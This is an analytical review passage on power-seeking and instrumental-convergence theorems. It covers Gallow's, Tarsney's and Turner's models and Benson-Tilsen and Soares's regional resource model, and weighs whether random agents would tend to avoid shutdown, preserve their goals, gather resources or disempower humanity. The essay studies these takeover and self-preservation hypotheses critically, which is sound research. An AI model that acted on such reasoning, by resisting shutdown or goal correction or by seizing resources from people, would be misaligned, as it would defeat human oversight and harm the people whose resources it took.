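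The effect is small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have one, two and four equally likely results, and an agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

In a grand-world decision with n acts, the agent chooses each act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act has higher expected utility than any one other act with probability 1/2. If it exceeds some of the others, its expected utility is more likely to be high, so it is also more likely to exceed the rest. The probability that it exceeds all n − 1 others is therefore at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

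An act gets close to this minimum if it spreads its probability over so many worlds that its expected utility is almost exactly μ. It is then the best act only when every other act's expected utility falls below μ. With ten acts the minimum is 1 in 512, which offers little reassurance either way, since it means only that we can't rule out any act, including taking over the world and shutting down.

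### Having more choices later

The even odds between two acts don't carry over to decisions with several steps. For these, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later point, working backwards from the last, and chooses its current act accordingly.

Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. A resolute agent has ten plans, and only one of them takes the first prize. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. If the values are independent draws from the same normal distribution, both agents wait on the first day with probability 9/10. In any pair of prizes, each is still equally likely to be the better one, but the agent can get nine of the ten only by waiting.

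This is a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and it can look like a bias towards survival. Gallow separates the two with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can end the game safely or play a round with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random agent is more likely to play, although a sophisticated agent is more cautious than a resolute one.

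A simplified version shows how strong this can be. Let the agent choose between one safe outcome and a single round of roulette, after which a survivor can pick any of nine other outcomes. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, dying has an average utility of 1/2 and the best of the nine outcomes has an average of 9/10. A sophisticated agent then plays with probability

1/6 · 1/2 + 5/6 · 9/10 = 5/6.

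The probability is still 3/4 if we set the utility of dying to 0 for every agent. These agents accept a substantial risk of death to get more options, but they would survive if they could get the same options by surviving, without the risk.

### Why Gallow finds no general bias to survival or resources

Neither bias closely matches Bostrom's list of subgoals. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since the agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is smarter. If the agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may also leave more to chance than ending its life.

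The same difficulty arises for eliminating humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend heavily on how they respond, which is hard to predict. People might also threaten the agent's future choices, but other agents tend to create decisions for it to make, so a world without people might offer fewer choices. Gallow doesn't claim to know how these effects balance out.

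One outcome can also be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to pick either.

These are good reasons not to infer catastrophe from the two biases, but they don't establish Gallow's verdict that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". Gallow's stated reason is that, for most of the subgoals, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. Such exceptions refute Bostrom's thesis only if they are common, and Gallow has no way of weighting decisions that would show that they are.

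### Keeping the same desires

Gallow does find a bias towards one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's final goals. Suppose an agent will choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it is indifferent to the change when it prefers a, and wants to keep its desires when it prefers b.

The agent may also care about whether its desires change. It then compares three worlds: one where it keeps its desires and gets a, one where it keeps them and gets b, and one where it changes them and gets a. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The agent therefore keeps its desires with probability 2/3, because doing so leaves two of the three worlds open. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions,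 but not all.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the usual argument for goal preservation. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that instrumental rationality requires the agent to keep it. On their view, an agent acts irrationally if it fails to take the required means to a goal it has. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it does not fail in this way at any time.

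In an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, as simplified by a critic on LessWrong, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, then stops painting on the second. Southan, Ward and Semler would find no fault with her on either day.

The critic replies that the agent goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic thinks this answer is mistaken, because leaving out a necessary means is what makes an agent irrational, no matter when the failure occurs.

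The critic seems right about expected utility maximizers. Such an agent ranks futures by the utility function it has when it chooses, and futures in which it abandons the wall usually rank lower. An agent could instead judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. It would have no such reason to protect its present goal, but as another commenter pointed out, it would have a reason to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

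In the same discussion, one of the paper's co-authors accepted that AI systems might well judge the future by their present goals, but said that this is a further assumption about AI systems, while the convergence thesis is supposed to cover any rational agent. That is a fair restriction on how to read the thesis, though Gallow's result already includes the assumption. Tarsney's model doesn't address the issue, because its agents are certain that their utilities won't change.

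### Similar worlds and a missing resource

Readers of Gallow's draft made two closely connected objections. One reader complained that none of the models contained an act like gathering resources or improving technology, so they couldn't show that agents wouldn't choose one. The reader proposed an environment with a million time steps and a world state described by a thousand numbers. The agent can edit the numbers a little at a time, or first improve its technology and then make larger edits.

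Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, including this one, and that any two complete plans would still be equally likely to be the better one. There would be a bias towards acquiring technology if more plans began that way, but a bias against it if those plans also left more to chance. Gallow called it "a pretty difficult question" which bias would be stronger.

The reader answered that comparing pairs of plans was irrelevant, because almost all of the best plans could begin by improving technology even if the two plans in any given pair were equally likely to be better. This is correct, as the prize game also shows. The reader also suggested removing both biases by making the environment predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology, and still expected improving technology to be favored.

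Whether it would win depends on the other objection, which several readers raised. They thought the independence condition unrealistic, because people and machines tend to value similar worlds similarly. A small example shows how much this matters. In it, the world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent has ten steps. On the first step, the agent can raise or lower the number by 1, or improve its tools. On each of the other nine, it can raise or lower the number by 10 if it has improved its tools and by 1 otherwise.

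Each of the three first acts leads to 512 possible histories. If the utility of every history is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, improving the tools has a 1/3 chance of being the best first act, as does each of the other two. Being able to make larger changes doesn't help an agent with such utilities, because histories with large changes are no more likely to have high utility than histories with small ones.

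Suppose instead that some agents want the number as high as possible and others want it as low as possible. With better tools they can reach 90 or −90, and without them only 10 or −10, so all of these agents improve their tools first. An agent that wants the number to end at 4 does better without the better tools, so correlated values don't guarantee that an agent will improve its tools. But the usual argument that agents will seek resources depends on an agent wanting more of something or wanting to reach a distant state, and desires drawn independently for each history almost never take that form.

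In reply to a more general doubt about whether the models matched reality, Gallow defended their way of spreading probability over desires as the most natural one available and a charitable reading of the thesis, and asked critics for a better one. One reader answered that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the distribution of goals that training produces. That may be the right standard for forecasting, but we can't use it to calculate anything until we know what that distribution looks like.

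### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney begins with a decision tree in which the agent chooses at some points and chance determines what happens at others. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its choice points, and so determines a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent can also randomize among strategies. Each position in the tree therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and an expected utility maximizer needs to know only that set to value the position.

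On this account, having more power means having access to a larger set of lotteries. Two branches of the tree can lead to the same outcomes, unlike in Gallow's grand-world decisions, so we can ask whether one branch's set of lotteries contains the other's.

Tarsney lets the utility function come from any distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities among outcomes doesn't change their probability. It must be regular, which means that every region of possible utility assignments has nonzero probability. And it must give zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals. Utilities don't have to be independent or symmetric around their mean.

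Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, breaking ties at random. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

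Tarsney proves a result for each of four ways in which one position can offer more power than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|
| All of the other position's lotteries, and more | Strict |
| All of the other's lotteries, with room to move in every direction around them | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
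| A relabelled copy, with room to move in every direction around it | Strict |

The first result holds because an agent with more lotteries available can still choose any lottery it would have chosen with fewer. Some utility functions, and all those close enough to them, make one of the extra lotteries strictly best, and regularity ensures that such functions have positive probability. Agents with other utility functions gain nothing from the extra lotteries and may choose between the positions at random. Agents therefore choose the more powerful position more than half the time, but not always.

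The second result is stronger because any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes can improve on the smaller set. It can take its favourite lottery from that set and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is still in the larger set.

For the other two relations, the larger set needs to contain only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Symmetry guarantees that a set and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery, and adding lotteries to the copy can't hurt. But it may not help either. Consider a choice between two branches, with probabilities for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 in that order:

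- Going up gives the single lottery 1/2, 1/3, 1/6.
- Going down gives a choice between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6.

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so the lower branch offers more power in this sense. Yet every agent chooses the upper branch if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the lower branch if it has the reverse preference. The two choices are therefore equally likely, and the extra lottery in the lower branch doesn't change the odds.

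Adding lotteries close to the copy breaks the tie, because some agents that prefer the original set to the copy alone will prefer the enlarged copy to both. Other agents will still prefer the original set. For example, if one branch gives an 80% chance of outcome 1, and the other offers only lotteries with roughly an 80% chance of outcome 2, an agent that cares only about outcome 1 will take the first branch however many lotteries the second has.

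### Survival, information and all-purpose resources

Tarsney argues that several of the familiar subgoals give an agent more lotteries to choose from. A dead agent can't affect anything, so death leaves it with a single lottery. If the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers everything that death offers and usually more. In most cases survival also lets the agent shift the probabilities in that lottery in any direction, and then every agent with randomly drawn utilities prefers survival.

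Free information similarly never removes a lottery from an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have done before. This is close to Good's theorem, a result in decision theory that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer. The same applies to money, energy and computing power, to the extent that they make the agent more effective at whatever it wants to do. Tarsney admits that this last case involves quite a bit of idealization.

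Gallow worries about results like these because some definitions of power make it useful by definition. If agents can get power without giving anything up, it is useful in the same way that birthday candles would be on those terms, and an AI with birthday candles is no cause for fear. Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary but points out that they also imply that agents will give things up to get power.

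Suppose an agent can stay in a weak position, or attempt to reach a strong one with a probability p of ending up in some bad outcome instead. It makes the attempt if

p < (value of strong position − value of weak position) / (value of strong position − value of bad outcome).

If the strong position allows movement in every direction from the weak one, the numerator of this fraction is positive for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so every such agent will accept some risk. But the largest risk an agent will accept may be tiny and varies from agent to agent, so this doesn't tell us how many would accept a given risk.

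The bigger limitation is that real choices involve trade-offs. Acquiring resources takes time, so it can rule out the outcome in which the milk arrives as soon as possible. The agent's new set of lotteries then no longer contains the old one, and the theorems about inclusion don't apply. Tarsney grants that real options will rarely if ever satisfy the first two relations exactly, but thinks they could still be useful approximations.

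### Why no complete ranking of power can work

Tarsney proves that if all we know about the distribution is that it meets the three conditions, no measure can rank every pair of positions by power and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose.

Three outcomes are enough to show this. In one position, the agent can veto one outcome and face an even chance of the other two. In the other position, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

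An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 is pleased by all but one outcome. It vetoes the bad outcome and gets 1 for certain, whereas boosting a good outcome would give it an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 is pleased by only one outcome. A veto leaves it with an even chance of that outcome, for an expected utility of 1/2, while a boost gives it 3/5.

| Agent | Value of a veto | Value of a boost |
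|---|---|---|
| Pleased by all but one outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
| Pleased by only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A distribution can contain only agents of the first kind and still be symmetric, as long as each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. The same goes for agents of the second kind. These two distributions aren't regular, since they rule out most utility functions, but regular distributions can come as close to them as we like. So nearly every agent chooses the veto under one permitted distribution and the boost under another. A complete ranking is therefore wrong for one of these distributions, whichever position it puts higher.

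An agent prefers the veto if its middle outcome lies more than a third of the way up from its worst outcome to its best. With independent uniform utilities, the middle outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, so the agent prefers the veto with probability 2/3. With exponential utilities, where very good outcomes are rare, the probability is 1/2.

Tarsney considers one natural measure of power: the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets of outcomes. In this example, the veto gives more power than the boost by this measure (0.69 versus 0.65), but agents who are hard to please still choose the boost.

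Gallow's condition of symmetry around the mean would settle this comparison. It makes a middle outcome exactly as likely to be near the bottom of the range as near the top, so the veto wins at least half the time. But this modest-looking condition excludes a population of agents that are mostly hard to please, and ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't obviously justify excluding it.

### Where the two models part

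The conclusions about resources depend most on the assumption about shared outcomes. Suppose an agent can aim for any of three outcomes and can acquire a resource for free. Without the resource, it gets the outcome it aims for with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. With the resource, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

If the possible outcomes are the same with and without the resource, every agent with any preferences among them takes the resource. If we instead treat an outcome with the resource and the same outcome without it as different worlds, and draw normally distributed utilities for all six worlds independently, only about 56% of agents take it. The other 44% happen to value the worlds without the resource more. The two setups differ only in whether an agent's utilities for the two versions of an outcome are related, since the resource does the same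 thing in both.

Sharing outcomes means assuming that these values match perfectly, while independence means assuming they are unrelated. Most goals that people discuss fall in between, probably closer to sharing. An agent that wants paperclips cares how many there are, and has little reason to care whether it bought a machine on the way, apart from the cost. But an agent might also dislike stealing or having its calculations interrupted, and Gallow is right that a model shouldn't exclude such preferences by definition.

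Tarsney also discusses such preferences about the agent's own actions. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, no goal can be absolutely convergent. Weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. The 56% figure fits this suggestion, since a slight majority of agents still take the resource even though their feelings about having it are random.

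Tarsney and Gallow also mean different things by a resource. Tarsney treats it as something that enlarges the agent's set of lotteries, whatever the agent wants. Gallow treats acquiring it as an act with drawbacks, alternatives and uncertain results, so whether it enlarges the set is part of the question. Tarsney's results mainly support the claim that resources would be useful once acquired. They don't bear on whether an agent would pursue resources unless it would give up very little by doing so. Some other models avoid this issue by making utility depend explicitly on resources, which is a stronger assumption than Tarsney's or Gallow's.

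Gallow's and Tarsney's models differ less on survival than they seem to. Both favour survival when it reliably gives the agent more to choose from. Russian roulette is different because only the safe option guarantees a particular outcome. None of Tarsney's four relations ranks the safe option against playing, so the theorems make no prediction for the case in which Gallow's agents risk their lives.

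### Near-absolute power

The lack of a complete ranking matters less if an agent could gain almost total control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more to an expected utility maximizer, whether it is easy or hard to please. Because expected utility changes smoothly with probability, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is worth nearly as much.

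Agents that would all take absolute power if success were certain can still differ in how much risk they would accept to get it, depending on their utilities. Suppose that the alternative to seeking absolute power is an even lottery over 100 outcomes, and that a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome. An agent pleased by only one of the 100 outcomes would make the attempt as long as its chance of failure was below 99%. An agent pleased by all but one would make it only if the chance of failure was below 1%.

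Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence results are more informative about the future if some AI systems will have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they will operate in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have limited control, and pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. That seems right, but it makes the relevance of the results depend heavily on a forecast about capabilities, which decision theory can't supply.

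An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would then mean disempowering others.

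## Simple, feature-based and resource-dependent rewards

The theorems of Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney cover agents that might value any outcome in any way. Goals that people specify have more structure. The score in Pac-Man, for example, depends on the dots the player has eaten, so it has a short description, and two screens that differ only in the position of a ghost get the same score. Shuffling the scores among all the screens can give those two screens very different scores, and the only way to describe the new scores is to list them.

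Almost every reward function in a symmetric family looks randomly shuffled. Suppose an environment has a million states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible reward functions, but fewer than 2 to the power of 1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits. So a tendency could hold for nearly all reward functions and still fail for every one that a program this short can specify.

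Some advocates of the convergence thesis already had goals with short descriptions in mind. The entry *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, an online reference work, starts with every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language. It keeps those that work as utility functions and that an agent could plan with in a realistic amount of time. A strategy counts as convergent if at least 90% of the remaining goals lead to it.

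Counting programs this way already favours simple goals. If the language allows a program to end with bits it never reads, a utility function that needs only k bits accounts for about 2⁻ᵏ of all 1,000-bit programs, because the other bits can be anything. The entry doesn't contain this count, only the question of whether 90% seems intuitively right.

### What a swap costs in description length

A simplicity prior gives a reward function a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight. The counting proofs swap rewards among states to turn a reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set, so we need to know how many bits a swap adds.

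Turner has given an argument for a single swap. We can describe the swapped function by taking the original description and adding instructions for the swap. If the instructions take c bits, the swapped function has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the original. No two originals have the same swapped version, so the functions that favour the larger set have, in total, at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of those that favour the smaller set. Ignoring ties, their share of the total is at least

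1/(1 + 2ᶜ).

Turner called this share non-negligible, but whether it is depends on c. The guaranteed share is about 1 in 1,000 if c is 10, and less than 1 in 10³⁰ if c is 100.

The stronger counting theorem uses N swaps to show that at least N reward functions favour survival for each one that favours shutdown. In an online discussion, one of Turner's co-authors suggested that something similar would hold under a simplicity prior, because the description of each of the N counterparts would be only a constant number of bits longer than that of the original. A critic replied that the description also has to specify which of the N swaps to apply, which takes about log₂ N bits. The co-author agreed and withdrew the claim.

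The extra log₂ N bits divide each counterpart's weight by N. Together, the N counterparts therefore have

N · 2⁻ᶜ · (1/N) = 2⁻ᶜ

times the weight of the original, which is no more than a single swap guarantees. With a million swaps, counting gives odds of at least a million to one in favour of survival, while the simplicity argument guarantees odds of only 2⁻ᶜ to one.

This is a lower bound, so survival could still be favoured by a wide margin. Turner expects the true share to be much larger, partly because many reward functions that favour keeping options open have short descriptions that don't require a swap, such as "one point for being in room 7". That seems right, but "one point for being switched off" is also short, so we can't tell from this which group has more weight.

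The critic also objected that c isn't a small constant. Turner's argument finds a suitable swap by searching through all permutations of the states, and the search program has to include a description of the environment. The critic thought this would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. The overhead is smaller if we can name the swap directly. For example, to exchange shutdown with a single room, we only need to name two states. But a swap that exchanges two large regions state by state may need a long description unless the environment is regular enough for a short rule, such as exchanging room numbers.

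The result also depends on the description language. Suppose an agent can settle in shutdown or in any of 1,024 rooms, and every goal rewards exactly one of these states. In one language, shutdown's name is the single bit 0, and each room's name is a 1 followed by ten more bits. Shutdown then gets a weight of 1/2 and the rooms get 1/2,048 each, or 1/2 in total, so the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2. In another language, every state has an 11-bit name, and that probability is 1 in 1,025.

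Each name's length differs by at most ten bits between the two languages, but that is enough to reduce survival from near-certain to about 50% likely. Mathematicians often treat such differences as unimportant because switching between general-purpose languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits.

A simplicity prior also puts weight on goals that give an agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Some of the shortest programs return the same reward for every state, which makes every action optimal.

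Turner's argument shows that goals favouring survival are not always much more complicated than goals favouring shutdown, at least where a short swap exists. But if a designer chooses simple goals, the odds that they favour survival may be much higher or lower than the counting theorems suggest.

### Rewards built from features

A common way to keep a goal simple is to score the world on a few measurable features. In the linear case, the reward of a state s is

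R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s),

where each f measures a feature, such as the number of dots eaten, and each w is the weight the goal gives to it. We can then ask what happens when we reassign the weights among the features, instead of the rewards among the states.

Turner illustrates this with six states. From the start, the agent can go left to a blank square that leads to a triangle, or right to a blank square that leads to a circle and a star. It can also stay wherever it is, and it maximizes its average reward. If every state has its own reward, the agent can settle in two states on the left or three on the right. The theorems then guarantee that going right is at least as good as going left for half of each orbit, or three-fifths if Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture is correct.

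Suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The agent can reach one shape by going left and two by going right. For any three weights, going right is therefore optimal under at least two-thirds of the ways of assigning them to the shapes. This tendency to go right is stronger than when the reward can depend on more than shape.

As with the earlier theorems, this fraction includes ties. If the three weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution and are equally likely to be positive or negative, the agent strictly prefers going right with probability 7/12 and left with probability 7/24. In the remaining 1/8 of cases, all three weights are negative and the agent does best on any blank square, including the one it started on.

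A different choice of features can weaken or remove the tendency. In the fork with shutdown and nine rooms, if the reward depends only on a state's category, and each category's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, then only the number of categories matters, however many rooms there are. Suppose instead that the reward depends on how many products of each kind a state contains, and that each kind's weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. If shutdown contains no products, and for each kind some room contains only that kind, then shutdown is optimal only when every weight is negative.

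| What the reward depends on | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| Which of the ten states the agent is in | 1/10 |
| Colour, with three colours of room and a fourth for shutdown | 1/4 |
| Whether the agent is running | 1/2 |
| Paperclips | 1/2 |
| Paperclips and staples | 1/4 |
| Nine different products | 1/512 |

If a designer wants paperclips and gives them a positive weight in the reward function, shutdown is never optimal, because a switched-off machine doesn't produce paperclips. In the usual examples of instrumental convergence, the designer likewise wants more of something, so the argument doesn't require counting how many possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

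Turner makes a similar point about strategy games in which the reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent has a reason to stay alive and collect that resource. If all the weights are negative, it gets rid of its resources and has no reason to avoid losing.

A counting theorem about states carries over to features only if, whenever a swap of states takes s to s′, relabelling the features of s gives the features of s′. This can fail on a grid where the features are the two coordinates. Suppose going left leads to the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exchanging the coordinates never turns a negative number into a positive one, so no relabelling turns the left options into the right ones. An agent that puts negative weight on both coordinates goes left, and it still does if we exchange the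 weights.

For every goal that a designer might plausibly choose and whose weights make the agent take the smaller set of options, at least one swapped version of those weights that favours the larger set must also be plausible. Adding plausible goals that favour survival makes this condition easier to meet, and adding ones that favour shutdown makes it harder.

Turner thinks people specify goals flexibly enough for the condition to hold in the situations that matter. The theorem doesn't support this claim about designers. Someone who might reward a robot for cleaning floors or for washing dishes satisfies the condition for a swap between those two tasks, but it doesn't follow that they might equally well reward it for breaking the dishes.

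### When similar states get similar rewards

Features group states into categories whose members are exactly alike. A weaker assumption is that similar states tend to have similar rewards, and some recent reinforcement learning work builds such assumptions into explicit priors.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover time-varying rewards from an agent's behaviour. Too many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, so they need a prior to narrow the options. They consider two priors: that the rewards are mostly constant and change infrequently, and that they combine a small number of features. They say real rewards are simple in many applications, and both priors fit this view.

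Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works on agents that train before anyone has chosen their task and then have to act well as soon as they receive a reward function. To train such an agent for good average performance, we need a distribution over the tasks it might get. Ollivier considers four:

- Every state has an independent, normally distributed reward.
- Rewards are normally distributed, and states that follow one another tend to have similar rewards.
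- One randomly chosen state has a reward and the rest have none.
- Several randomly chosen states have rewards of random size, some of them possibly negative.

The second of these makes a reward function r less likely the larger the value of

the average of (r(s) − r(s′))² + α · the average of r(s)²,

where the first average covers recorded moves from a state s to the next state s′, and α is a positive number. The first term penalizes differences between neighbouring states. The second penalizes large rewards.

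Correlated rewards of this kind matter for Thorstad's Dreamland. A far-sighted agent with independent rewards entered Dreamland with probability 0.9 when there were 81 dream states and nine rooms.

To model an agent that values the dream states similarly, we can give every state a normally distributed reward with the same mean and variance, and correlate the rewards of the dream states. The agent then chooses Dreamland about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and about 26% of the time at 0.9. If all the dream states have the same reward, it chooses Dreamland 10% of the time, as it would if Dreamland were a single state. So the number of dream states matters gradually less as the correlation rises, but still matters considerably at 0.9.

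A prior that sounds uninformative can still make shutdown optimal more often. In Ollivier's independent prior, the variance of a state's reward is one divided by the state's frequency in the training data, so rare states tend to have more extreme rewards. In the fork, suppose shutdown makes up 1% of the data and the nine rooms share the rest equally. Shutdown's reward then has a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 3 for each room, and shutdown is optimal about a third of the time instead of a tenth.

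Ollivier doesn't present these priors as descriptions of people's actual goals. Suppose an agent can reach every state and stay there, is very patient, and can record only one number about its reward function. Under any normally distributed prior, smooth or not, its best approach is to check the reward at just two states and go to the better one. Ollivier suggests that such narrow behaviour may reflect a mismatch between the prior and the tasks people find interesting, and recommends mixing several priors. Ollivier doesn't discuss survival or resources, but the result suggests that smoothing alone doesn't make a random distribution realistic.

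### Taking resources from regions the agent doesn't care about

An agent whose reward depends on only a few features is indifferent to most of the world. This removes some of the reasons it might have had to keep its options open, but it also means the agent can use up many things without lowering its reward.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent acting in a universe divided into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. Each action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent carries everything it has left into the next step.

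A resource can be anything that makes further actions available. Examples include energy, matter, and technology that converts one resource into another. A spacecraft also qualifies, because it lets the agent affect a region it previously couldn't.

The agent's total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region's final state. If a region has the same utility in every state, the agent is indifferent to which state it ends in. The agent knows how everything works and picks the best available plan.

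The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. The formal definition is stricter than the example because it requires the agent to get its resources back at every step.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region h, and let u be the highest total utility it can achieve in the other regions without additional resources. If a cheap lunch in h yields the resources for a plan that achieves more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts new resources from h. This is because a plan that extracts nothing from h can achieve at most u elsewhere, and what happens in h doesn't affect the agent's utility.

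The result also holds for an agent that cares about h to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's utilities for the best and worst states of h. If the extra resources raise its total utility from the other regions by more than Δ, every optimal plan still extracts resources from h, because the agent can lose at most Δ there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which ruins the bit permanently and gives one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

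Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, g and h, and the agent cares only about g, where all the bits start at 0. Without touching h, it can burn two of the bits in g and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns the four bits in h instead, it can turn all four bits in g into 1s, for a score of 4.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in this universe doesn't leave h alone, whatever its values are, because it burns the bits there if it cares little about them and rearranges them if it cares a lot. This is slightly too strong, since the agent may leave h alone if the bits there are already arranged the way it likes. Suppose they are all 1s and the agent gives each of them a weight of w, compared with 1 for a bit in the other region. Burning two bits in h lowers the score there by 2w and raises the score elsewhere from 2 to 3, so the agent leaves h as it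 is if w is above 1/2. If people lived in h, the agent wouldn't leave them alone unless its preferences happened to match theirs.

### How much the regional model assumes

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, because we already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly. But the argument for existential risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including some that care about people.

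The theorem implies that agents that care will take resources from people if they can do enough good with those resources elsewhere. Thorstad points out that most decision-makers should sometimes move resources from one place to another. To conclude that a catastrophe is likely, we'd have to show that agents are likely to find a transfer worthwhile even when it permanently disempowers humanity. The theorem doesn't show this, because it takes the agent's utilities as given. In the Bit Universe, the designers could give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

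Thorstad also suggests ways to make agents resist harmful trade-offs. For example, an agent could estimate how likely people would be to judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore the action if that likelihood was too low.

The criticism is right about what the theorem leaves open, but giving the human region a large weight is only a partial solution. The weight determines how much the region matters to the agent, while the rest of the utility function determines which outcomes the agent prefers there. In the Bit Universe the agent prefers 1s, so a large weight helps the inhabitants only if they want 1s too. Specifying what real people want is harder than choosing a large weight.

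We could use sampling to estimate how many agents meet the theorem's conditions. If every state of every region has an independent utility from a continuous distribution, the probability of complete indifference to any region is zero. Most of these agents may still take resources if they are useful in many places. Suppose a reusable technology from h lets the agent choose the best of ten states in each other region instead of the best of two. With utilities uniform between 0 and 1, this raises the agent's utility by an average of 10/11 − 2/3, or about 0.24, per region. The agent can't lose more than 1 in h, so with five other regions the average total gain is larger than the greatest possible loss.

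Feature-based goals often leave an agent indifferent to most of the universe, as when it wants to keep one button pressed. In such cases, the goal's structure strengthens the argument that the agent would take resources.

The model makes it easy to act on that indifference, though. The agent acts in every region at every step, so working in h takes no time away from anything else. Only the final state matters, so the agent loses nothing by delay. These assumptions remove the drawback that stopped Gallow's milk-delivering AI from collecting resources.

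Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent would lose little by taking our resources compared with what it would gain. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the biomass on it holds about another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They also argue that the presence of more energy elsewhere in the universe wouldn't by itself give an agent a reason to leave ours alone, because it could take both. This reply is reasonable if the agent is powerful enough to take both easily. They admit that the model doesn't show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way.

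The Arbital entry argues that an agent would use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making paperclips meets this condition, and so does keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, because the agent can always use more energy to build better defences for the button. The main exception is an agent that has a task it can finish with bounded effort and is also penalised for affecting the rest of the world. According to the entry, few utility functions in a simple language are likely to have both properties. This may be true, but it is a guess, because nobody has sampled utility functions from that distribution.

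### Why many goals compete for the same few levers

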